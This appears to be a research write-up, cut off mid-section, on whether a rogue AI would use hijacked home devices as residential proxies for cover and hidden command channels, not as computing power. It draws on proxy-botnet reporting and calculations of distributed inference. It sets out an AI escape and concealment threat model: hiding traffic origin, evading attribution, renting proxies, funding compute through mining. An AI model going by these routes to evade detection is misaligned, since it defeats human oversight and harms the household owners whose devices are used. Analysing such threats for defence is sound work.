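# Hijacked devices as proxies and cover for a rogue AI, rather than as computing power

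## The argument and the terms it uses

A botnet is a set of devices running software that lets someone other than their owners control them remotely. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer, operator or any other human. Some writers on AI risk have supposed that a rogue AI would build a botnet, and most of them have assumed it would use the processors to run more copies of itself. A less familiar argument is that household devices such as routers and television boxes are nearly useless for running a capable AI model but valuable for their internet connections. Traffic relayed through a home looks from outside as if it started there. A rogue AI that controlled many such devices could use them to send traffic from ordinary home internet addresses, hide where that traffic starts, and direct other machines.

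### Botnets and home addresses

Botnets are best known for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which the controller has every device send traffic to one target at once, until the target can no longer serve its real visitors. In an early case, according to a Newsday opinion piece, a student named Paras Jha used some 40,000 bots to attack Rutgers University in 2014 and went on to develop Mirai, botnet software whose variants are still in use.

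Relaying traffic through hijacked devices attracts less attention than using them for flooding attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet of at least 700,000 poorly secured devices that had set records for flooding attacks, overhauled it so that they could rent hundreds of thousands of the devices to proxy services, which relay other people's traffic. Krebs called the new business more lucrative and more sustainable than the old one. State-backed groups have made a similar move. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies warned of a widespread shift towards networks of compromised devices in *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre, one of the partners, says that these networks consist mainly of home and small-office routers, along with smart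 devices. Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes the advisory as saying that the networks' users connect in a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way". Flooding and relaying both use a device's connection and very little of its processing power.

A home connection is worth renting for its IP address, the numerical label that lets machines on the internet find one another. Each request reaches a server with the address of the connection that sent it, so that the server can reply. The server's operator can look up which company holds the address and roughly where it is, but not who is using it. A home usually has one public address, which the router shares among phones, laptops and televisions, and some providers put many households behind a single address.

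Internet providers assign residential addresses to homes and small businesses, while cloud and hosting companies hold the addresses of data centres. Websites and banks treat the two differently, partly through IP reputation, a score or label that predicts from an address's history and owner whether its traffic is abusive. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counts a data-centre address among the simplest warning signs (*Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies*). Home addresses are much harder to score, for several reasons given in *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Providers change their customers' addresses regularly, so a bad record soon attaches to the wrong household. Browsing habits vary so much between homes that there is no standard pattern to compare against. The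 owner's family may also be using the connection at the same time as a stranger who is routing traffic through it, so a site that blocks the address will probably turn away real customers.

The cover also depends on where people expect traffic to come from. In *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, the journalist Whittaker (2026) writes that traffic from an American suburb is unlikely to cause the alarm that a flood of connections from Moscow or Pyongyang would. A bank is less likely to question a login from the customer's own city, according to the FBI's March 2026 public notice, *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*.

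### The path of a relayed request

A residential proxy is a service that routes a customer's traffic through devices with residential IP addresses. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, studied three such services by running the software that turns a machine into a relay and recording more than 116 million traffic flows.

Suppose a customer wants a page from an online shop. The customer's request goes first to the gateway, a server that the proxy provider runs. The gateway chooses a household device, in a particular country or city if the customer has asked for one, and forwards the request to it. This device, called the exit device, contacts the shop as though its owner wanted the page. The shop sends the page to the exit device's address, and the exit device passes it back through the gateway to the customer. The shop never receives the customer's address,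 but the gateway does, which is one reason why hiding an address from a website differs from hiding it from an investigator.

Huang and colleagues first tried to run their relays on rented cloud machines, but the software of all three providers would not work there, giving an error message to the effect that the address did not qualify. In the United States they got round this by using servers at a university, whose network all three providers accepted. The providers rejected the cloud machines because of their network addresses, even though a cloud server has far more processing power than a television box.

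*Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) explains that to route traffic through homes, an operator needs code running on devices inside them. Some devices come with the code already installed. Others get it through an app, often as a proxy SDK, a software library that enrols the device as an exit device. Residential proxies and botnets therefore overlap but are not the same thing. IST says that very few devices in these networks carry malware and that most run seemingly normal software with a relay function inside. By contrast, SocksEscort, a service that an operation led by the U.S. Justice Department disrupted in March 2026, infected routers with malware and sold access to them. The FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service* (2024) describes 911 S5 as both a proxy service and a botnet, and gives its size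 as more than 19 million compromised IP addresses rather than as an amount of computing power.

A relay can offer two kinds of protection, which people often confuse. Anonymity means that observers cannot tell who is behind the traffic. Cover means that observers do not notice the traffic, because it looks like ordinary household use. A publicly listed proxy may provide anonymity, but it provides no cover because its address attracts suspicion. A person's own home connection provides cover without anonymity. Both kinds of protection matter for attribution, the work of finding out which machine, person, organisation or AI system is responsible for an action. They also matter for the command channel, usually abbreviated C2, which is the route by which a controller sends instructions to remote software and receives results. The FBI lists disguising command channels among the ways criminals already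 use residential proxies.

### What a rogue AI would want

Researchers expect a rogue AI to seek resources because it has to keep running to do whatever it is trying to do. Running takes computing power, which costs money unless the system steals it. The system also needs access, meaning accounts and machines that let it act. People who discover it will probably try to shut it down, so time before discovery is a resource too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers most of these needs under autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and spread without human help. This involves earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing copies, adapting to security measures and hiding its operations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also includes the possibility that a self-replicating agent would evade detection and conceal its copying.

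Most of this is still prediction. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a speculative forecast, gives the most detailed picture of rogue AIs at large. It is a variant of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress. In this version, developers openly release a capable model in mid-2026, and some people set copies loose, carelessly or on purpose. By November, about 100,000 instances are running. About 70% of them exist to earn money, and they spend most of their earnings on more computing power. Later a stronger model joins them, and some of its instances rent machines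 from cloud companies. The defences also focus on computing power. Governments build systems to monitor it and make cloud companies check who their customers are.

Everyone in this story competes for computing power, which sits in data centres. Many of the most harmful AIs fail to hide their activities and get shut down, but the summary and first half of the scenario include no home devices or proxies. In one episode that bears directly on the argument about relays, a cloud company becomes suspicious when several accounts make large purchases in cryptocurrency and then run unusually heavy workloads. A home internet address would not have disguised either sign, but it might have helped earlier, when the company was deciding whether to accept the new accounts.

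### Who has made which part of the case

A hijacked device can supply processing power, a position on the network, or the data and accounts stored on it. The argument compares only the first two, although a saved banking password might be worth more than either to an actual intruder.

Nobody appears to have published the full argument. The closest partial statement found in searches is in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm (a self-spreading program) driven by an AI model and tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines. They write that each captured machine provides either computing resources or "reach for further attacks". Machines with a graphics processor ran a copy of the model. Weaker ones, including smart devices, sent their questions to those machines and served as footholds for the next intrusion. Over seven days, the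 worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines.

This is good evidence that an AI-driven attacker can use weak devices without running a model on them. It isn't evidence about disguise, because Guan and colleagues use "reach" to mean access to more machines, and they deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

Other writers come close to this argument but focus on computing power. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay on what an AI without a body could do in the world, lists IP addresses among the gains from a botnet of consumer devices and servers, but says the goal is to acquire processing power. It leaves open whether large models could run on such a network. *Defense Against The Super-Worms* predicts more confidently that botnets will soon run models spread across many devices, on the grounds that the phones, tablets and laptops in one home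 can already share the work of running a very large model. If that is right, the contrast between weak computers and useful relays is much less sharp.

The literature on proxies thoroughly documents the value of home IP addresses, but the customers it describes are human criminals, spies and data collectors, so applying its findings to a rogue AI is an inference.

### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument needs these steps:

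1. Household devices add little to running a capable model. This is a claim about hardware, and so open to calculation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* supports it in general terms, noting that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. (See "Why household devices are weak AI computers but adequate relays".)

2. Household addresses are useful and scarce. Their usefulness is well documented. Scarcity here means that an outsider cannot simply order home addresses as one orders cloud servers, because somebody has to get software onto a device in each home. (See "The market in residential addresses".)

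3. Relaying hides the origin of traffic well enough to matter. There is plenty of evidence that it works for human offenders against websites and banks. How well it works against a determined investigator is less clear. (See "What a relay hides and what it leaves visible".)

4. A rogue AI would need what relays provide. This is inferred, partly from general expectations about concealment and partly from what human offenders do. (See "Command channels, hosting and mass web collection" for the possible uses, and "What AI agents have done with other people's machines" for the record so far.)

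5. It could not get the same thing more easily elsewhere. This too is inferred, and it looks doubtful from the start, because a rogue AI with money could become a customer of an existing proxy service and never hijack anything. (See "Whether a rogue AI would need a botnet, and how long it would last".)

Premises 1 to 3, if true, show that a hijacked household device is more useful as a relay than as a computer to anyone who controls it, whether a criminal gang or an AI. The prediction that a rogue AI would actually take over household devices for this purpose also requires premises 4 and 5. If only premise 5 is false, home relays would still be useful to a rogue AI, but it would rent them, and the proxy providers and whoever handles the payments would be best placed to notice. If premise 1 is false, a botnet could be used for computing and relaying at once, and defenders would have to plan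 for both.

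## Why household devices are weak AI computers but adequate relays

A relay only has to pass on each web request, whereas a machine running a language model has to read gigabytes of data for every word it writes. Premise 1, that household devices add little to running a capable model, depends on this difference. The premise holds well for television boxes but poorly for gaming PCs.

### What a language model needs

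A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it must finish each token before starting the next. For each token, the machine combines the text so far with the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Because the processor reads the weights again for every token, they have to be in memory that it can read quickly. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but which weights they use changes from token to token, so the machine still has to keep all of them available.

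How fast a machine can read its memory usually limits how fast a model produces text. The H100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for data centres, reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), a technical post by Prime Intellect, a company that pools GPUs over the internet. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 27 GB. An H100 could read all of that in about 8 milliseconds, which allows at most about 120 tokens a second in a single conversation. The machine also has to store intermediate results for the text so far, called the KV cache. For Llama-2 13B, an older open model, Prime Intellect calculates a cache of 3.35 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens, though newer designs need less.

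Ordinary household devices are far less powerful than the hardware used in the May 2026 experiments of *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The models with 27 and 35 billion parameters each ran on one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The largest, with 122 billion, ran on two H100s with 80 GB each.

Engineers have two main ways of splitting a model that is too big for one machine. In tensor parallelism, every machine holds a slice of every layer, and the machines exchange partial results within each layer. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds several complete layers and passes its output to the next machine. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, 2025) found that tensor parallelism loads the network heavily but answers short requests faster, while pipeline parallelism sends the least data but takes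 longer overall. Tensor parallelism's constant exchanges are too slow over the public internet, and Prime Intellect considers pipeline parallelism the only workable choice for very large models on consumer hardware.

### What the hijacked devices have

The X96Q, a cheap Android television box, is a fair example of the hardware in a proxy botnet. *Kimwolf Exposed*, a study by the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab, lists it among the models that the Kimwolf botnet had infected. According to CNX Software's *X96Q Android 10 TV Box Shows Up with Allwinner H313*, the box has 1 or 2 GB of memory, 8 to 16 GB of storage and a four-core 1.35 GHz processor. A reviewer at AndroidPCtv tested the 2 GB version and found 1 GB of memory and 9 GB of storage free. A 27 GB AI model would not fit in the box's storage or its memory.

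Routers and cameras are weaker still. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes attackers moving from these devices to televisions and set-top boxes, which have more processing power and equally poor security. Television boxes are therefore among the most powerful devices commonly found in these botnets.

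### A model spread over television boxes

The figures in this table are calculated, not measured. They assume that each parameter takes 8 bits, each box provides 1 GB for weights alone, and the boxes form a pipeline in which each passes its result to the next. They also assume that each link between homes takes 50 milliseconds and that computation on the boxes is instant. The last box sends the finished token back to the first, so there are as many links as boxes.

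| Model size | Memory for weights | Boxes and links | Delay per token | Answer of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 27 GB | 27 | 1.35 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters | 122 GB | 122 | 6.1 seconds | 51 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 7 hours |

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can easily write 20,000 tokens on a single job. That would take the smallest of these models seven and a half hours and the largest more than eleven days.

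If all 27 boxes were in one city, with 10 milliseconds between them, the network would add only 0.27 seconds per token. But this still assumes instant calculation, which is far too optimistic. Suppose a cheap box reads its memory at 4 GB a second. It then needs a quarter of a second to go through its 1 GB of weights, and 27 boxes working one after another need 6.75 seconds. With 50-millisecond links, the total is about 8 seconds per token, so the slow memory adds much more delay than the network does.

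For the trillion-parameter model, a simple pipeline may not be the best arrangement. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for tensor parallelism in which the network delay per token is the number of layers, times the exchanges per layer, times the duration of one exchange. Assuming 60 layers, two exchanges per layer and 50 milliseconds per exchange, the delay is 6 seconds. That is slower than the small model's pipeline but much faster than the large model's, which takes 50 seconds. Six seconds is a minimum, because each exchange lasts as long as its slowest participant, and a thousand boxes in a thousand homes would have to synchronize 120 times per token.

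### Tests over real and simulated internet links

Researchers have built systems that run large models over the internet, though on machines with GPUs. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) presented Petals, which they used to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. In one test, BLOOM ran on 14 servers in Europe and North America, some personal and others belonging to university laboratories, and produced 0.83 tokens a second for a single user.

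Their controlled tests also separate the effect of delay from that of bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second. With ten RTX 3090 gaming GPUs and ten simultaneous users, cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second lowered each user's speed only from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens a second. Then raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds reduced it to 0.34. The machines send only a few kilobytes per token, so more bandwidth hardly shortens the time each message takes to arrive. Borzunov and colleagues also calculated that without compression BLOOM would need 44 RTX 3070 GPUs and 44 rounds of communication per token, so they compressed the weights to fit more of the model on each machine.

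Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came to the same view of long chains in *Parallax*. Their scheduler for volunteers' GPUs uses as few stages as it can, because an extra stage usually adds more communication time than it saves in calculation. A botnet of devices with 1 GB of memory each would have to use many stages.

Home devices also go offline. XLab mentions people switching their television boxes off at night and leaving them unused on holidays. When a machine in the chain goes offline, its part of the cache is lost. Borzunov and colleagues simulated such failures with a 7-billion-parameter model split into four stages. When one handover in a hundred failed, a system that started over after each failure dropped from 17.1 tokens a second to 0.18 on short texts, and on texts of 1,024 tokens it did not finish within an hour. Their method, which keeps a copy of what each stage has received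 and passes it to a replacement, still ran at 3.38 tokens a second. A chain of home devices could therefore keep working after losing boxes if spare boxes held the same layers, but a chain of hundreds has many more chances to fail than a chain of four.

### What a relay needs

An exit device does much lighter work. Suppose that an agent opens one 3 MB web page every ten seconds, continuously. The exit device receives each page from the website and sends it on to the gateway, which uses about 2.4 megabits a second in each direction. It needs a few megabytes of memory at most, because it can forward the page in small pieces as they arrive. The detour delays only the exchanges with the website. Each page might arrive half a second or a second late, which is less time than the chain of 27 boxes would need for a single token.

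*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan et al., 2026) puts typical home connections in pooled computing at 20 to 500 megabits a second. The agent's browsing would use 12% of the slowest of these connections. But that range is meant for volunteers with good GPUs, and the owners of cheap television boxes may have slower lines. QiAnXin XLab counted the largest shares of infected devices in Brazil and India. On a line that uploads at 5 megabits a second, the agent would use nearly half of the capacity, and the family might well notice during a video call.

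Spreading the traffic across devices solves most of this. The agent's pages total about 26 GB a day, or 260 MB per home if 100 devices share them, which is less than an hour of streamed video. The X96Q would handle that load through its wired port, which carries up to 100 megabits a second, although the AndroidPCtv reviewer found its Wi-Fi very poor.

A home relay is too slow for very large transfers. Sending the 27 GB model through one 20-megabit line would take three hours, and sending the trillion-parameter model would take more than four and a half days. A rogue AI copying itself between data centres would therefore have good reason to avoid home relays.

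Kimwolf's operators seem to have judged their devices the same way. ThaiCERT reports that more than 96% of the commands sent to infected devices turned them into proxies. A count of commands is only a rough guide to a botnet's purpose, because a single burst of attacks can dominate the total. QiAnXin XLab recorded 1.7 billion flooding commands in three days of November 2025. But XLab also describes proxying as the botnet's main use outside such bursts. The command list it recovered from the software includes proxying, flooding, remote control and file handling, but nothing specifically for running an AI model.

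### Serving many requests at once

All of the delays above apply to a single conversation. In a practice called batching, a machine that has read a set of weights uses them for several conversations before reading the next set. This raises total output considerably without making any one conversation faster. It is very well suited to work such as summarising a million documents, where total output matters rather than the time each summary takes.

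Chen and colleagues designed their system, BloomBee, for this kind of work. They split a 30-billion-parameter model over three RTX 5090 gaming GPUs, limited the links between them to 20 megabits a second to imitate a slow home connection, and ran 32 requests together. It produced 67 tokens a second in total, about two per request. Bandwidth matters again here because the machines have to send the results for all 32 requests at each step. In an earlier test with machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, data transfer between sites took up 57% of the running time.

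Prime Intellect reports in its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* that contributors connected over 1,250 GPUs in three days, and that the combined network produced four million worked solutions to reasoning problems. The company split models too large for a single server, such as DeepSeek-R1, across machines belonging to different people. So pooled computing over the internet can do useful work with very large models. But the GPUs in the pool ranged from RTX 4090 gaming cards to data-centre H200s. BloomBee leaves out any machine whose processor or connection is too slow to add anything, so it would probably exclude a television box.

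Prime Intellect shows that lengthening a pipeline raises total output only if the machines spend longer processing a token than the data spends crossing a link. GPUs connected over the internet often don't meet this condition, since they finish in under 20 milliseconds and then wait about 100 for the network. Television boxes would meet it easily, but only because they are so slow, and they would run out of memory when batching many conversations. At the 3.35 GB of cache per full-length conversation that Prime Intellect calculates for Llama-2 13B, 32 conversations would need about 107 GB, and hence more than a hundred additional boxes.

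Their processors set a further limit, however the controller arranges them. If each box performs 40 billion calculations a second, which is generous for this type of processor, a million of them could do as many calculations as about 40 H100s, using Prime Intellect's figure of 989 trillion a second for one H100. That is roughly the raw calculating power of five ordinary AI servers with eight GPUs each, before any loss to slow links and switched-off boxes. The comparison is only approximate, because neither kind of hardware reaches its peak when generating text. A rogue AI with no other hardware might accept this much computing power, but it is little for the effort of breaking into a million homes.

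### Gaming PCs and hijacked servers

Household machines with good GPUs are an exception. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB, so it fits on one card with room for its cache, and generating text requires no internet traffic between machines. Prime Intellect notes that eight such cards can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at the full 16 bits. A hijacked company server may have even better GPUs and a fast connection to other servers.

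This objection narrows the premise but does little to weaken the argument about proxy botnets, because most devices in those networks are weak. Still, "household device" is too broad a term. A botnet of a thousand devices that included one gaming PC would have one machine worth using for AI, and its controller would have good reason to look for it. The PC's owner might notice sooner, though, because running a model at full load makes the fans spin, slows down games and adds to the electricity bill, whereas a relay can go unnoticed for a long time.

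### Smaller models

Models of a given ability keep getting smaller, so the calculation for 27 billion parameters could soon be out of date. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of the research institute RAND analysed test results for more than 5,000 openly available models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing needed for disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns using models below 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them.

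Puri uses "consumer hardware" to mean machines like a high-end Apple desktop, which is far more powerful than a television box. A box with 1 GB free could hold a 1-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, which takes up half a gigabyte. At the assumed 4 GB a second, it could produce up to eight tokens a second, faster than many people read. Such a model might write simple messages or sort text into categories. It would be less likely to plan and carry out a long task successfully, and the smallest model in the self-replication experiments was 27 times as large.

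If the size needed for a given ability fell tenfold once more, a model with 2.7 billion parameters could match today's 27-billion-parameter models. It would take up about 1.35 GB at 4 bits, slightly more than the X96Q has free. Counting on this would be a mistake, because Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and a high score does not guarantee a useful model. But the objection is serious. The most capable models would still be far too large for hijacked boxes, but each box could become good enough to run a modest agent of its own. The premise would then be true only of an AI that needed more than a modest agent could provide.

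### Cryptocurrency mining and other divisible work

Criminals have long used hijacked machines to mine cryptocurrency, so weak devices evidently have some computing power worth stealing. Mining suits them because it divides into independent pieces. A miner tries one number after another until the result of a calculation meets a set condition. No attempt depends on an earlier one, so the machines barely need to communicate, and a machine that switches off loses only its own attempts. Ten thousand slow machines can therefore do the same work as a smaller number of fast ones. The owners of the machines pay for the electricity, so even very inefficient mining can be profitable for the thief.

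Tong and colleagues name SETI@home, a volunteer computing project, as a precedent for pooling GPUs. It sent pieces of radio-telescope data to people's idle computers, and each computer could search its piece for signals without waiting for the others.

Text generation lacks this property because each token depends on the one before it and, in a split model, on every machine in the chain. Separate requests are independent of one another, so batching and small models are the most promising ways to use weak hardware. A rogue AI could also get round the problem indirectly by mining on hijacked boxes or selling proxy access through them, then renting GPUs with the proceeds. The model would then run in a data centre, and the boxes would only supply income.

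### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 currently holds for television boxes, routers and cameras when the task needs a model of about 27 billion parameters or more and an answer within minutes. It does not hold for machines with large GPUs, and it is weaker for small models and for bulk work that can wait. A controller with a mixed botnet could run models on the few strong machines and route their traffic through the many weak ones. Premise 1 is therefore a claim about how a rogue AI would divide up the devices it had taken. The weak devices would be useful to it mainly for their home IP addresses, if those addresses are worth the effort of getting.

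## The market in residential addresses

Proxy services rent out millions of home internet addresses, usually for a few dollars per gigabyte of traffic and sometimes for a few cents per address per month. This demand supports the first half of premise 2, that household addresses are useful. It is less clear that they are also scarce. A seller must first gain control of a device or connection, but so many companies and criminals have done this that a customer can rent an address for a few dollars.

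Most customers pay for access to a pool of homes and don't care which home they get. *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, by Santos, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, describes rotating proxies, which give the customer a new exit device after one or two sessions. By the time a website has marked an address as abusive, the customer is already using another. A single home address would soon be worthless to someone testing thousands of stolen passwords. Large pools are therefore worth more than small ones, which gives providers a reason to enrol as many devices as they can and to exaggerate how many they have.

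### How devices enter the pool

Some services pay householders openly. Honeygain's app pays people for spare bandwidth (Amir, 2026, *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands*). In August 2025 Krebs on Security reported that DSLRoot, one of the oldest proxy networks, was paying an American householder $250 a month to keep two laptops plugged into a fast home connection. The householder, who claimed to be an Air National Guard member with top secret clearance, had begun to question the arrangement on Reddit, where security professionals reacted with disbelief. The householder had consented, but apparently without much thought about who would be using the line.

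More often the software comes inside another app. Proxy providers pay developers to include a proxy SDK in their games, free VPNs, PDF viewers and screensavers. In June 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported on a survey of the LG and Samsung television app stores by Spur, which tracks proxy services. Each store had about 3,000 apps. More than 42% of the LG apps and over a quarter of the Samsung ones contained proxy SDKs, about 2,000 apps in total.

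People in these cases often consent only in name. Many of the television apps disclose the arrangement in small print and let the user opt out. Include Security, a security firm that studied the apps, objected that few people can read a legal document with a remote control, and that the on-screen prompt does not make clear that a paying stranger will use the connection. A child can enrol the family television by installing a game. Amazon forbids these proxy apps on its televisions, and Roku reportedly does too. Maynard Koch, a network researcher in Dresden, explained in iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* that some free VPNs also put bandwidth sharing into their terms of service, which lets the proxy provider call its addresses "ethically sourced".

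Other devices are sold with the software already installed, or download it as soon as the owner turns them on. BadBox 2.0 grew in both ways into a botnet of more than 10 million uncertified Android devices, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Some owners installed its malware themselves, with apps from unofficial stores, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). None of these owners had agreed to relay strangers' traffic.

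Criminals also break into devices that were clean when their owners bought them. SocksEscort's router malware, AVrecon, targets about 1,200 models from manufacturers including Cisco, Netgear and TP-Link. The Hacker News reports that the attackers replaced the router's built-in software with their own version and turned off its update function, so the infection was permanent.

One enrolled device can also expose others in the same home, because proxy traffic comes out inside the household's network, behind the router that normally blocks outsiders. Synthient, a proxy-detection company, found that the operators of the Kimwolf botnet rented access to another provider's exit devices and used it to infect television boxes on the same home networks. Krebs on Security (2026) put Kimwolf at more than 2 million devices in January 2026, two-thirds of them television boxes with no built-in security.

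These methods overlap because a criminal who already controls a device can install an ordinary commercial SDK on it and collect the commission. Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* describes criminals who approach proxy services and offer to install their SDKs on large numbers of devices for a fee per installation. As Krebs on Security pointed out in its report on Aisuru, a consent box then offers little protection, because the botnet's operator can accept the terms in the owner's place. A provider could therefore require consent from every user and still have many exit devices whose owners had never heard of it.

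### Evidence of scarcity

Synthient has some evidence that easily hijacked devices are becoming scarce. Several botnets now compete for the same badly secured television boxes. Their operators delete one another's software, block rivals, and sometimes break the boxes by accident. Attempts to infect devices through proxy networks are slowly declining, which Synthient attributes to this competition.

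A proxy provider can also get addresses that look residential without putting software on a device in anyone's home. Santos lists renting blocks of addresses from internet providers as one of the more legitimate sources. Spur describes a less honest version, in which a proxy seller tricks an internet provider into routing a large number of addresses and then resells them. In June 2025 Krebs on Security reported on a study of Ukrainian internet addresses, large blocks of which had ended up with proxy and anonymity services hosted at some of America's largest internet providers. Most of the supply still depends on software in homes, but these other sources make residential-looking addresses less scarce than that requirement suggests. Spur says addresses obtained in bulk change far less often than those of real household devices, which ought to make them easier to recognise and block.

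### Popa and NetNut

A dispute over a botnet called Popa shows how hard it can be to tell whether device owners have consented. NetNut is a large proxy service owned by Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed company. In June 2026 several security firms published evidence that NetNut's customers had been using Popa's devices, most of them cheap television boxes. Popa appears to only relay traffic. It registers the device, keeps an encrypted connection open and creates a tunnel whenever a customer needs one.

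Qurium, which hosts websites for other organisations, came across Popa in May 2026 while investigating a flood of automated page requests to its clients from more than 1.4 million addresses. It recognised some of the domain names because QiAnXin XLab had listed them in 2025 as part of the system that controlled Popa's devices. Most of the older control domains had stopped working in July 2025, after Google and its partners acted against BadBox 2.0, and somebody had registered dozens of replacements immediately afterwards. But one of the domains now in use was older and belonged to Ninjatech, a company founded by Moishi Kramer, whose LinkedIn profile says he is NetNut's vice president of research and development.

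Synthient analysed the Popa SDK and its traffic, and concluded with high confidence that devices running the SDK were forwarding requests from NetNut's customers. It also examined more than 20 of the apps and other products that distributed Popa and saw none of them ask for consent, although recent versions of the SDK can do so.

Kramer told Krebs on Security that Ninjatech had closed about five years earlier after selling the SDK, which he said was designed to run only with the user's consent. Buyers and resellers could have changed it since. He denied that he or NetNut ran Popa's infrastructure, or that he still controlled the Ninjatech domain. Alarum called the findings "demonstrably inaccurate assertions and flawed deductions" and objected to the word "botnet", saying that its SDKs share bandwidth without compromising the device. It added that NetNut checks its customers and considers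 notice and consent very important.

Kramer's account could explain why old Ninjatech code turned up in a network he did not run. It does not explain how NetNut's customers came to use that network, unless NetNut was buying capacity from whoever ran it, which is possible because proxy companies constantly buy from one another. But Google Threat Intelligence Group later sided with the security firms. It stated that NetNut fills its network by distributing SDKs for televisions and streaming boxes, and that parts of NetNut's software had also turned up in BadBox 2.0. After the FBI seized NetNut's domains in July, Alarum's lawyer told Krebs on Security (2026) that the company would cooperate with investigators looking into any misuse of its infrastructure.

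Synthient and Spur have a commercial interest here because both sell proxy-detection tools. But Qurium and Synthient reached the same conclusion from different evidence, and the traffic Synthient recorded is stronger evidence than a domain registration. Premise 2 depends less on who ran Popa than on the fact that a publicly traded company's customers were relaying traffic through homes whose owners had probably never agreed to it.

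Alarum's statement about checking customers is also in dispute. Spur said that an individual could sign up with NetNut and pay without any real verification, and that some resellers asked for only a throwaway email address and $5 in cryptocurrency.

### XCPE, installed by the manufacturer

On 2 November 2026 Google announced that Videostrong Technology, a Chinese manufacturer, had put a backdoor called XCPE into its television boxes. The backdoor infected more than 1.3 million devices. BadBox 2.0 had spread on uncertified devices, but choosing a certified box would not have protected buyers from XCPE, because Videostrong was a certified manufacturer whose products had to pass Google's security tests. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), the boxes passed because they loaded the malware only when the buyer first started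 them.

The malware reinstalled itself from a protected part of the box's storage after every restart, so deleting it did not help. It also turned off Android's built-in malware scanner and erased the records of what the user had agreed to, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026).

Google has high confidence that Videostrong was responsible. It found that the malware had its own dedicated servers and appeared in many models and brands over several years, and it does not believe that a single rogue employee was to blame (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*). Videostrong sold access to other groups, which loaded their own software onto the boxes. How much Videostrong earned from this is unknown (TechRadar, *Google leads takedown of massive XCPE malware botnet*).

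Google named several proxy services whose SDKs the infected boxes had downloaded, including NetNut, Traffmonetizer and AppSalt, also known as Honeygain. The same service could therefore relay traffic through people who had installed Honeygain's app to earn money and people who had only bought a television box. A website receiving the traffic could not tell whether the owner of the relaying device had agreed.

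Oxylabs, a Lithuanian proxy company that Krebs on Security connected with Honeygain, said it had no record of Videostrong. It suspended a supplier linked to a malware loader and sent a formal legal inquiry, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Google and Partners Dismantle XCPE Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). This response is plausible because SDKs pass through several intermediaries in this business, but it also means the company did not know how some of its exit devices had joined.

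Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative". Google estimates that its action also cut off access to at least 10 million more devices. These belonged to Videostrong's customers, who had other ways of infecting them, so they should not count towards XCPE.

### How many exit devices are infected

Popa and XCPE show that some exit devices belong to people who never agreed to this use, but not how common this is. Santos tried to measure how common it is with sinkholes, which are servers that researchers use to record the addresses of infected devices. Infected devices regularly contact certain domain names for instructions, so if researchers get control of one of those domains, the devices contact the sinkhole instead.

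Santos chose 30 proxy services from a list of more than 150, selecting ones that made few checks on their customers. Between 19 January and 15 March 2026, Bitsight used accounts with these services to record the addresses of their exit devices. It made nearly 990 million observations of about 53 million different addresses. Bitsight counted an exit device as infected if the same address had contacted one of its sinkholes within the same 24 hours.

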